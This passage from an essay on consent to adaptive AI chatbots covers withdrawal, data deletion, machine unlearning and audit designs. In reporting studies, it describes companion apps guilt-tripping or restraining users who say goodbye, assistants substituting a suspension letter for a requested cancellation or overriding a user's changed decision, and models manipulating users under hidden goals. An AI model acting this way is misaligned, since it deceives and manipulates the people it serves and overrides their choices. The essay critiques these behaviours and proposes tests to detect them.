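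Ruth may only want to stop the conversation, which she can do by closing the app, though the chatbot may press her to stay. She may want to keep the service without the adaptation, which she can do if the provider has built a version that works without her history. Or she may want the provider to erase what it has stored and inferred. The provider can delete her chats and saved memories, but deleting everything derived from them is harder, and removing their influence from a trained model is harder still. She may also want to undo the effect the adaptation has had on her, but deleting data can't do that.

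### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ruth turned on Memory with one tap, the provider can't make her write to customer support to turn it off. After withdrawing, she can also ask the provider to erase the data, and the provider must do so unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

Withdrawal isn't retroactive, so whatever the provider did with Ruth's data between January and June under valid consent stays lawful. That seems fair, since a guest who is asked to leave at midnight hasn't been trespassing all evening. But the rule protects a provider only if the consent was valid, and it wasn't valid if the provider hid something important to get it.

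The rule also compares only how easy the two steps are. Ruth may be able to turn off Memory with one tap and still lose five months of accumulated help.

### Saying goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which tells the company that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond to these farewells. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app.

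Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for wellbeing, never used any of them, so a company can evidently build a companion app that lets users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

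| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing the user to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
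| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care." | None | 16 seconds |

The hint made people curious, and the other tactics tended to make them angry enough to answer back, so they stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

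An extra minute of chat is a small loss, and the experiment doesn't show that these replies keep people subscribed longer. In another experiment, people who read the clingy or restraining replies were more inclined to quit the app. But the hint, which delayed people most, had no such effect, so companies may not lose customers by using it.

For consent, what matters is how a provider interprets the extra minute. Someone who has said goodbye has ended her permission for that conversation, and if she then stays to argue with the chatbot, she hasn't renewed it. A provider that trains on time spent would nevertheless count her irritation as success. The chatbot should normally say goodbye and stop. (If a farewell suggests that the user may be suicidal, of course, the chatbot should respond to that.)

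### Changing direction without leaving

Ruth may want to keep the chatbot but have it stop treating her as the person she was in March. Suppose she spent the spring using it to work out why she should stay near her father. In June she decides to take a job in another city and asks it to write a letter accepting the job.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026) tested how six models handle such reversals. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing with the model whether to remove an employee called Alex, then asked for a message that went against the position they had reached, such as an email offering Alex his job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without the history, they fulfilled all 130.

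In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the models' 90 replies carried out the decision, while 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead.

Yang then gave 360 people the role of an investor who had publicly backed a startup and later decided to pull out. They asked an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Forty-five of the 60 sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. As a group, the 60 felt no more pressure to change their minds than people whose assistant had written the letter they asked for.

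When the assistant openly questioned the decision, fewer people sent a letter (47 to 60%, compared with 88% when it obeyed), but every letter they sent was the one they had asked for. Open disagreement therefore has a drawback, but it leaves people in charge of what they do. If Ruth's chatbot raises doubts about the job, it should do so alongside the letter she requested.

The experiment probably overstates how often people would miss such a change in real life. Participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, and the money was imaginary. Even among those whose assistant obeyed, 43% ended up preferring suspension. The history was also part of a single conversation, so the effect of memories stored over months remains untested.

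An earlier instruction should sometimes override a later one. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. But the programmer had set that rule deliberately, whereas Ruth never asked anyone to hold her to what she thought in March.

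### Asking a chatbot to forget

Ruth might also type "please forget what I said about my father". This can fail because systems often shorten a long history before the model reads it. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) compared full histories with versions about 5% as long. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to pick which of four replies best suited the user. On most kinds of question, the short versions worked as well as the full histories.

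The exception was a set of 30 questions in which the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. GPT-5.6-terra chose correctly 73% of the time with the full history, 57% with retrieved sentences, and 40% with a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 90% of the time with the full history, 73% with retrieved sentences, and 57% with a summary.

The likely reason is that the summary kept the preference and dropped the request to forget it. This makes sense because Hayashi and Shin asked for summaries under the headings of preferences, background and concerns, and a retraction doesn't fit naturally under any of them. But they didn't test this explanation, and they noticed the pattern only after seeing their main results, in a small set of invented conversations.

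Dedicated memory systems also handle retractions poorly. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, asked 40 questions about things that simulated users had explicitly taken back. Their own system scored highest, with 37.5% correct, while two others scored 2.5%. It detected only 19 of the 40 retractions.

A provider's software should therefore act on a withdrawal itself instead of only passing it to the model as text. When Ruth asks the chatbot to forget something, it should find the stored items, show them to her and delete them once she confirms.

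### What happens to a deleted fact

Deleting the stored items is difficult because information from one message can end up in several places. Suppose Ruth wrote in March, "My father is ill, so I don't want to move far." The message is in the chat log. That evening the system saves a memory, "User's father is ill". A week later it writes a summary that describes her as looking for a job while caring for a parent. From the summary it infers that she prefers jobs within an hour of home. If the provider trains on conversations, a later model may learn from the message too.

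If Ruth deletes the chat, she may remove only the message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, notes that a summary written before a deletion can still contain the deleted fact, and that many systems "forget" an item by lowering its priority, so the right question can still bring it back. The inference about commuting is the hardest to find because it no longer mentions her father or illness, so a search for either would miss it.

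Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information survives deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in test conversations and had a model write memories from those conversations. After the original messages were deleted in the ordinary way, someone with a copy of all the files could still recover 70 of the 71. Some copies survive for purely technical reasons, such as backups. They also found that mem0, an open-source memory program, wrote the text of deleted memories into a separate history table.

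The obvious remedy is to delete everything derived from the message as well. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested this with 200 invented profiles. A model could still reconstruct the deleted fact 73.5% of the time when only the source was deleted, but never when everything recorded as derived from it was deleted too.

But a summary usually draws on many messages, so deleting it destroys much that Ruth wanted to keep. If each memory draws on *f* messages and a user deletes a random share *p* of her messages, the chance that a memory keeps all its sources is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. If she deletes 1% of her messages, about 96% of memories that draw on four messages survive, but only 37% of those that draw on a hundred. Ameur and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories written from four messages at a time, and 73% of those written from whole sessions.

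The system can rewrite the lost memories from the messages that remain, though it must run the model again to do so. Still, how cleanly Ruth can withdraw in June depends largely on how the provider builds memory in January.

The provider must also know which memories came from which messages. Ameur and colleagues solve this by encrypting each memory with a key that the system can compute only from the keys of everything the model read when writing that memory. Destroying a message's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them. Nobody could then recover any of the 71 secrets. The method can't help if Ruth repeated the fact in another message, if a copy has left the system, or if a model has learned the fact in training.

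A model can also work out a deleted fact from the memories that remain, such as, in Ruth's case, mentions of Thursday visits to a hospital and a conversation with her father's consultant. *MemCut* (2026), another test of deletion, found that facts a model had to piece together through a chain of relationships were usually the easiest to recover after deletion.

### What the evaluations measure

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, November 2026) reviews research on privacy in AI assistants that learn from one user over time, including how researchers test withdrawal. It finds that studies often use the same name for different measurements. One system, Reglos, marks a fact as withdrawn and instructs the model not to use it. A test can show that the model follows this instruction, but not that the provider has erased the fact from summaries or backups.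 Passing that test might be enough for Ruth if she only wanted the chatbot to stop bringing up her father, but it wouldn't be enough if she feared a data breach.

One paper rechecked a set of studies and found that none followed a personal fact all the way through use, learning and withdrawal. The paper's simulations suggest that incomplete records are a serious weakness. When half of the records linking memories to their sources were missing in unbroken stretches, a cleanup missed 79% of the items derived from the withdrawn fact.

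Lin and colleagues also point out that withdrawal can't undo disclosures the system has already made. If Ruth's chatbot told a recruiter in April that she wouldn't relocate, deleting the provider's data in June won't remove that message from the recruiter's inbox.

### Removing a fact from a trained model

If a provider has trained a model on Ruth's message, the most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without it, but this is usually too expensive to do for one person. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

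Deleting a user's data from a model doesn't yet work well enough for providers to promise it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods and found that none met all four criteria: the model loses the data, it keeps its other knowledge, outsiders can't tell that someone requested a deletion, and the provider can show evidence of the deletion.

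Their own addition improved most of the results, but it has the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts that reveal the deleted data. The provider would therefore keep running a model that had learned from Ruth's message. Rejecting those drafts might keep the fact out of the model's answers, but it would be odd to call that deletion.

Unlearning is also hard to verify. A common test checks whether a model responds to the deleted records as it does to records it was never trained on. A model retrained without the deleted records should pass. But in *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) found that small models retrained this way failed on one of two datasets, because the comparison records were a poor match for the deleted ones. On the other dataset, where the test was sound, none of the three unlearning methods they tested removed the records without leaving traces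 or damaging the model. Larger models might behave differently.

Ruth can't easily check for herself either. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that people can't see which of their details a model has memorised, so their deletion requests may leave some out. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even a successful test of the model can't establish that the information is gone from separate memory or that later updates won't restore it.

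Permission to train is therefore close to permanent, and providers should ask for it with that in mind. They could say plainly that they may be unable to undo the training, and they could wait a few months before training on a conversation so that people have time to change their minds.

### When leaving costs a companion

Under the GDPR's preamble, consent isn't freely given if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Suppose a man has talked to an AI companion every night for two years. He learns that the provider uses the conversations for advertising, and he wants this to stop. The provider will only close his account, which takes one click but means losing the companion.

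A choice can be free even if it means losing a lot. People give up good jobs and end long friendships, and a patient who stops taking a useful drug loses its benefits. Some of the losses from leaving a chatbot are like this. If the man asks the provider to erase everything it knows about him, he can't complain that the companion no longer recognises him.

But losing the companion because he refuses advertising is different, since the companion could work without it. By tying the two together, the provider gives him a reason to keep a permission he wants to end. It might fairly charge him to replace the lost income, but it shouldn't make access to two years of conversations depend on that permission.

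The provider may also be the reason leaving is hard. Yang collected a public report from someone who planned to delete some AI companions but shelved the plan after the companions cried and begged. If the provider cultivated the attachment that keeps people from leaving, their staying is weak evidence of consent. Mandava and Millum would probably say that consent remains valid as long as the person has a reasonable alternative. Someone with friends to talk to has one, but someone who has confided only in the AI for two years may not, and the product may be part of the reason.

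A provider can greatly reduce what a user loses by withdrawing. It can offer separate choices and a portable history, let people pause before deciding, and erase more carefully. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, deleting a fact along with everything derived from it also removed all the unrelated information they checked. Rebuilding the memory as though the fact had never been there kept that information in 22 of 24 cases. The man might be far more willing to lose one conversation than the whole relationship.

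### When the influence can't be undone

Suppose Ruth turned down a job in April partly because the chatbot kept reminding her of her father. In June, the provider can erase every trace of him from its systems, but the job is no longer available, and she may still see her choices the way the chatbot taught her to.

Medical research has long dealt with a similar problem. A participant can leave a drug trial but can't return the doses she has taken. Under US federal rules, she can leave at any time without penalty, and where it matters, researchers must explain beforehand what leaving would involve and how to do it in an orderly way. The researchers can usually keep the data they have already collected because removing it could bias the results, but a chatbot provider rarely has such a good reason to keep Ruth's data.

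By analogy, a provider owes a departing user some aftercare. Someone who depends on an AI companion should be able to stop using it gradually. The provider should also stop benefiting from the system's influence on the user. If Ruth withdraws because the chatbot had been influencing how much she trusted it, the provider should also suspend the email access she granted in June until she has had a chance to reconsider it.

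The provider also owes Ruth an explanation, much as psychologists debrief people they have deceived in an experiment. It could tell her what the system had inferred about her, what the system was meant to achieve and which of her decisions it might have affected. If the provider's chatbot praised everyone's work too highly for a week in April, Ruth should know that this included her cover letter.

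Telling people that they were flattered may not undo the effect. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false feedback about their performance on a task. Even after learning that the feedback was invented, people who had been praised still rated their ability more highly. Debriefing worked better when the researchers also explained that such impressions tend to persist. So Ruth may need to be told both that she was flattered and how flattery can keep affecting her after she knows about it.

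The comparison with research is limited because researchers know what dose each participant received, while a provider may have little idea how its chatbot changed Ruth. She may also want the provider to erase the records that would help explain the change. The provider should therefore offer her the explanation before deleting the records. If she declines, it should delete them right away.

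## How to test whether consent holds

A provider can publish an honest notice, promise that its chatbot will adapt only within an agreed range, and offer a delete button without checking whether any of these works. Ruth may misread the notice, the chatbot may leave the range after a hundred messages, and the note about her father may still affect its replies after she deletes it. Researchers in medicine and AI have built tests for some of these problems, but tests for the others have only been proposed.

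### Whether people understand what they accept

The simplest check is teach-back. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, defines it as explaining something, having the listener explain it back, then correcting any mistakes and checking again. If Ruth explained the chatbot's notice back as "it remembers my CV", the provider would know she had missed the part about inferences. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive methods with feedback or teach-back appear to work better than other ways of informing patients before surgery. Asking people whether they have understood is a poor substitute. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, how well patients thought they understood differed from their measured comprehension.

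But a person can repeat a fact without believing that it applies to her. The MacArthur competence instruments, which are structured interviews about a particular medical or research decision, check for this. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the treatment version, which scores four abilities: understanding (0 to 6), appreciation (0 to 4), reasoning (0 to 8) and expressing a choice (0 to 2). Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. Ruth would do well on understanding but badly on appreciation if she correctly explained that the chatbot agrees with people more in long chats, yet felt sure that it is always frank with her.

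Structured questions seem worth using. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five doctors from different specialties interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia and judged their competence to consent. The doctors' judgements varied widely and had little relation to scores on a structured scale. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments that found the most empirical support for the MacArthur ones.

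Interviews that assess capacity to consent would still need adapting for chatbots. The treatment interview takes 15 to 20 minutes and has no pass mark. It covers one decision at one time, so a good score in January would show little about how well a person understands a different decision in June. Providers could use its question about appreciation without interviewing every user.

For an adaptive system, a more direct test is whether people can predict what it will do. In the proposed full version, participants would read the notice and then a description of a situation, such as a user making a factual mistake after a hundred messages. They would estimate how many times out of ten the chatbot would correct the user. Researchers would run the chatbot in many such situations and measure how far the estimates were from what it did. They would also collect estimates from people who hadn't read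 the notice. If those estimates were just as accurate, reading the notice hadn't helped people predict the chatbot's behavior.

Existing studies cover parts of this test. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a chatbot's instructions, predicted six of its traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, and rated the same traits after chatting with it for ten minutes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error for an ordinary assistant was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after it. For a role-playing chatbot, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. People who got no extra information about the model became more confident that they could predict it, but no more accurate. In an earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people misjudged how strongly a chatbot would show 11 of 15 traits.

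Explanations can also raise users' confidence more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that when 28 people saw a model's explanations of its answers, their confidence in predicting its next answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A provider therefore shouldn't treat users' confidence as evidence that they understand.

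A consent test should also score people against behaviour that matters to users, such as whether the chatbot corrected a mistake. Karny and colleagues compared participants' ratings with activity inside a small Llama model, not with what the model wrote. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although the internal measure had indicated the opposite on every turn. The replies may have misled the participant, or the measure may have missed the kind of empathy that people care about.

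If people fail such a test, the notice hasn't conveyed what it was supposed to. Their consent may still be valid, because on Bromwich and Millum's view a person can knowingly accept a system she can't predict. So the questions should cover the limits of the agreed range and the provider's known tendencies, rather than every detail of the chatbot's behaviour. A pass doesn't show that users understand the notice in practice, since study participants have to read it and Ruth can click past it.

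### A worked example with invented numbers

Medicines sold without a prescription pose a similar problem, because no doctor is there to explain the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to test whether buyers understand it. Researchers might ask participants whether a pregnant woman may take the drug, and then ask why, since people who guess get a yes-or-no question right half the time. Before the study starts, the researchers set a target level of comprehension for each important message, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

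A chatbot provider could use the same method. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the provider finds that its chatbot corrects a false claim 90% of the time at the start of a conversation but 70% of the time after a hundred messages. The provider tells users in a notice that the chatbot "tends to agree with people more" in long chats, and wants to know whether they understand this.

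Participants read the notice and then a story about Sam, who gets a fact wrong after chatting with a chatbot for three hours. They say how likely the chatbot is to correct him now compared with at the start, choosing "more likely," "less likely," "equally likely" or "don't know," and explain why. An answer counts as right only if the person chooses "less likely" and gives a reason that fits.

An independent body has set the target at 80%. To pass, the provider needs more than 80% of its sample to answer correctly, because a sample can come out well by luck. The whole 95% uncertainty interval has to lie above 80%. If the provider expects that 85% of people understand, and wants a 90% chance of passing if it is right, the number of participants it needs is:

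*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.28 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a notice that only 80% of people understand to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives the 90% chance of passing, and 0.05 is the gap between 80% and 85%. The result rounds up to 617, so the provider recruits 620 people.

Of these, 527 (85%) answer correctly. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from 82.0% to 87.6%, so the notice passes. If only 510 had answered correctly, the result would have been 82%, but the interval would have started at 79.1% and the notice would have failed.

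Of the 120 people in the sample with low literacy, 84 (70%) answer correctly. The confidence interval for this group is 61.3% to 77.5%, entirely below the target. The FDA wants studies large enough to assess such groups. Here the sample as a whole passes, so the overall result alone would have hidden this group's clear failure. The provider should rewrite the sentence and test it on new people.

A regulator or an independent standards body should set the target before anyone collects data, after hearing from users, including those whom a misunderstanding would hurt most. The provider shouldn't set it, because it benefits from an easy target. Statistics can't determine what target is acceptable, because that depends on what happens to the people who misunderstand. With a million users, a target of 80% allows up to 200,000 such people. The regulator or standards body might accept 80% for a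 sentence about tone and require 95% for one saying that the provider can't remove a conversation from a trained model.

### Whether the chatbot stays within the agreed range

Suppose the notice promises that the chatbot will never try to persuade people to share more data. To test this, an auditor would sample long conversations and count the replies that break the promise. Ding and colleagues' method of questioning copies of a conversation is useful here. They discard each copy afterwards, so the test question can't influence the rest of the original conversation.

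Google DeepMind has used a similar count to evaluate manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, in Gemini 3 Pro's replies about public policy. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. Both versions had instructions to change people's minds, so Ruth wouldn't necessarily meet manipulation that often. But the result does show that a provider can't rely on an instruction to be honest.

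The researchers used another model to do the counting and checked it against human ratings of 499 replies. Such checks are essential because judge models can give conflicting results on whether behaviour has changed at all, as they did in Ding and colleagues' tests of drift. Where possible, an auditor should count something plainer, such as whether the chatbot brought up email access when the user hadn't.

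Detecting rare violations takes large samples. If a chatbot breaks a promise in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 conversations without a violation are still compatible with a rate of one in a hundred, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

A random sample of users could miss harm to the people most at risk. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded manipulation. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 users would include about 60 such people, and even if none of them had a bad conversation, the true rate among all such users could still be 5%. An auditor should therefore sample extra conversations from vulnerable users, or simulate such users.

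A violation is fairly strong evidence against the provider, which has done something it said it wouldn't. A clean result shows only that the auditor found no violations in the conversations sampled, not that users understood the range or accepted it freely.

### Whether people would have agreed

Voluntariness is harder to test because the chatbot may have influenced the people judging whether their consent was voluntary. One proposal is to randomly assign volunteers to use either an adaptive chatbot or a fixed one for a few months. Researchers would then show the adaptive group a record of how the system had adapted to them and why, and ask whether they would have agreed to this at the start. Researchers would also ask people who had never used the system whether they would agree to it.

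A user's approval isn't enough to show that consent holds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, looked for ones that might undermine a person's beliefs, values or actions. These had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. But users who showed signs of having already acted against their own values or judgement often expressed regret.

The fixed chatbot is needed because simply using a chatbot changes people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of an intake survey, or one with no personal information. Several changes, including how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use and not from personalisation. Without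 the third group, the researchers might have attributed these changes to personalisation.

Showing people the record also has precedents. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages so they could first hear what participants thought had been happening. Smith and colleagues took their 12 pilot participants back through their own conversations and discussed the points where their replies had changed. Researchers should also check that people take in what they are shown. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, only 79.1% of the people who saw a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent recalled it correctly.

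The closest precedent for the final question is a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). People picked a book and could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Real choices are better evidence than people's opinions about what they would have done. But someone can resent a sales pitch and still want the book, so keeping it doesn't mean they accepted the persuasion.

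People who have never used the system have no record of their own to judge, so they could read an anonymised record of someone else's use. But it is easier to be strict about a stranger's chatbot than about one's own, so the adaptive group should judge the same anonymised record as well as their own records.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the adaptive group say they would have agreed, compared with 40% of people who never used the system. The chatbot may have made its users more accepting, or they may have learned that it is useful, as Ruth might learn to value blunt criticism when her letters improve. To help tell which, researchers could show another group of non-users independent evidence of the benefits, such as how many more interviews the adaptive group got. If about 80% of this group would agree, the benefits probably explain the difference. If only 40% would, influence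 becomes a more likely explanation, though people may also learn things from using a chatbot that they couldn't have learned from evidence beforehand.

If most informed non-users would refuse the adaptation, the provider has little reason to think its users accepted it freely. If most would agree, the adaptation is reasonable to offer, but the provider still has to ask its users.

### Whether deletion worked

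To test withdrawal of consent, an auditor could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, except that one in each pair also contains a fact such as a father's illness. The auditor would delete the fact, then ask the same questions from both accounts, including indirect ones about which jobs to apply for. Judges would then guess from the replies which account had held the fact. If the replies contain no trace of it, the judges should be right about half the time. This design is a proposal, though it resembles comparisons researchers use to test machine unlearning.

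Chatbots give different replies to the same question, so the auditor should also include pairs in which neither account ever held the fact. These show how different two accounts can look by chance. With only 200 pairs, judges who were right about exactly half might still be able to tell the accounts apart slightly better than chance, because the 95% interval would run from 43% to 57%. The auditor should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. Ding and colleagues did this when they tested whether shortening a conversation changed drift, treating anything within 0.08 points on their scale as no real change.

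If the judges can reliably pick out the account that once held the fact, the deletion has failed. If they can't, the system may still hold copies that the questions didn't reveal. Following Lin and colleagues, an auditor checking a provider's claim to have erased the fact therefore also needs to inspect everything derived from it, and test again after the system restores old data or writes new memories.

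### What an average shows about one person

In the hypothetical study, 93 of the 620 people didn't understand the notice. If Ruth were one of them, her consent wouldn't be informed even though the notice passed. The voluntariness test has the same problem, because even if 80% of people would have agreed to an adaptation, the other 20% wouldn't have.

Results may not carry over between groups or topics. Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study tested 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had more effect on financial decisions than on health choices, and results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. Replies with the highest number of manipulative cues weren't consistently the most effective, so counting cues can't replace measuring how replies affect people.

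Population tests are still useful for finding consent procedures that fail many people. For a serious permission, the provider can also use teach-back to check the individual's understanding. Before Ruth shares her email, the provider could ask her to say in her own words what it will be able to read and how it will use that information. If she gets this wrong, the provider can explain again before accepting her consent. This would take her less than a minute.

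### Consent to the tests

Some of these tests expose people to the influence they measure, so participants have to agree to it. Full disclosure can spoil the result, since someone who knows that a chatbot will flatter her may discount the flattery. Researchers usually compromise, as Velez and colleagues did when they warned participants about persuasion but not about its subject. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, the consent form mentioned mild persuasive language and the option to stop at any time, but participants learned about the incentive only afterwards.

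People can agree to an experiment in which researchers withhold some details, within limits that the participants know. A provider could invite users to join a testing panel on similar terms, and promise never to test anything involving their health or money. Those who joined would probably be more relaxed about adaptation than other users, so the provider might overestimate how many people would accept it. That bias is a real drawback, but testing people who never agreed would be worse.

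If researchers explain a study's full purpose only at the end, people who leave early may never learn it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants learned the full purpose in the last part of a survey and could then withdraw their data, but some people left after chatting and didn't finish the survey. In *Tailored to you*, the researchers also debriefed people who dropped out early, and let participants ask to have their data permanently removed. In a pilot, they had found that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

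### Who holds the evidence

Most of these tests need information that only the provider has, such as which version Ruth used and what its training rewarded. Outsiders can get some of it from users who donate their own files, as in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, but they can't tell from these files what the provider was trying to achieve. If the provider never kept a record of its adaptations, testers also have nothing to show people in the voluntariness test.

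Providers can run good tests themselves, as Google DeepMind's work on manipulation shows, but medicine gives a reason not to let whoever wants the consent judge the results. According to *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, and most did so by asking whether participants had any questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that in nearly 83% of them, nobody confirmed the participant's understanding. The two studies covered different people, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on self-reports.

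An independent auditor should choose which conversations to examine, have access to the provider's logs and be free to publish failures. It should also open ordinary accounts without telling the provider, because a provider that could identify the auditor's accounts could make the system behave properly just for them.

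## Protections that do not depend on consent

Some users will misunderstand even a notice that passes every test, and a user who understood it in January may be deciding under the chatbot's influence by June. Some legal scholars therefore think that a user's agreement shouldn't be her main protection, and that the law should limit what companies may do to her even if she agrees.

### Solove's case against relying on consent

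The law usually gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach "privacy self-management". In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that even careful people can't do this. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to manage each one separately, and much of the harm comes from combining information that people gave at different times.

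Ruth has only one chatbot to manage, so the number of organisations matters less to her, but how her information is combined matters a lot. When she asked for bands like Nirvana, she had no way to weigh how that request would affect which jobs she heard about in June.

But Solove would keep consent, because a government that decided every use of data for people would leave them even less freedom. He calls this the consent dilemma, and *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) proposes a way out. The law now tends to treat consent as either present or absent, so one yes gives a company a wide licence. Solove would treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between the two, and let it permit much less.

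A company relying on murky consent would have four duties. It would have to ask for consent without trickery and in a way that suits the risk. It also could not go against people's reasonable expectations, put its own interests ahead of theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. Breaking any of these duties would make the consent invalid. For example, if people wouldn't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, it couldn't start doing so just by adding a line to its privacy notice, or even by getting them to click to agree.

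Solove also thinks stricter consent rules can backfire. A company that infers consent from silence knows its permission is doubtful and may be careful. Once it has a record of everyone clicking "accept", it may feel entitled to do more, even though many people clicked only to close the pop-up. He wants companies to stay unsure whether their permission would survive a challenge.

In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, Elvy (2024) replies to Solove that consent should be meaningful whatever the risk. Solove would accept a failure to opt out as consent when the risk is low, but Elvy finds it unclear where low risk ends. She also thinks courts can judge consent better than he suggests. In *Sgouros v TransUnion* (2016), a US appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything on the page and in the material it links to.

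Elvy's worry about risk is especially serious for adaptive systems, because a memory that is harmless in February can become harmful by June. A court that examines the consent screen can't tell whether five months of friendly conversation led the user to agree. The other duties Solove proposes are useful because they apply even when the consent screen is clear.

But his duty about expectations has its own weakness. Elvy notes that large technology companies shape what people expect. If every chatbot flatters its users, a reasonable person will come to expect flattery, and a provider could then flatter Ruth without thwarting any expectation. The duty to put her interests first doesn't have this problem.

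### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

The legal scholar Jack Balkin gives the fullest version of that duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). He compares online services with doctors and lawyers, whose clients can't easily monitor them and have to trust them. The law treats such professionals as fiduciaries, people with special duties to those who depend on them. Balkin would give online services similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would apply in addition to the contract, since a company could otherwise escape them by rewriting its terms.

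In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog ask whether loyalty means doing what people ask or what is best for them. These differ if Ruth asks for nothing but praise. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, they choose people's best interests, but only "to the extent of their exposure", meaning what people expose by sharing data and using the service. On this view, the provider mustn't use what Ruth reveals against her, but it has no general duty to steer her towards a good career.

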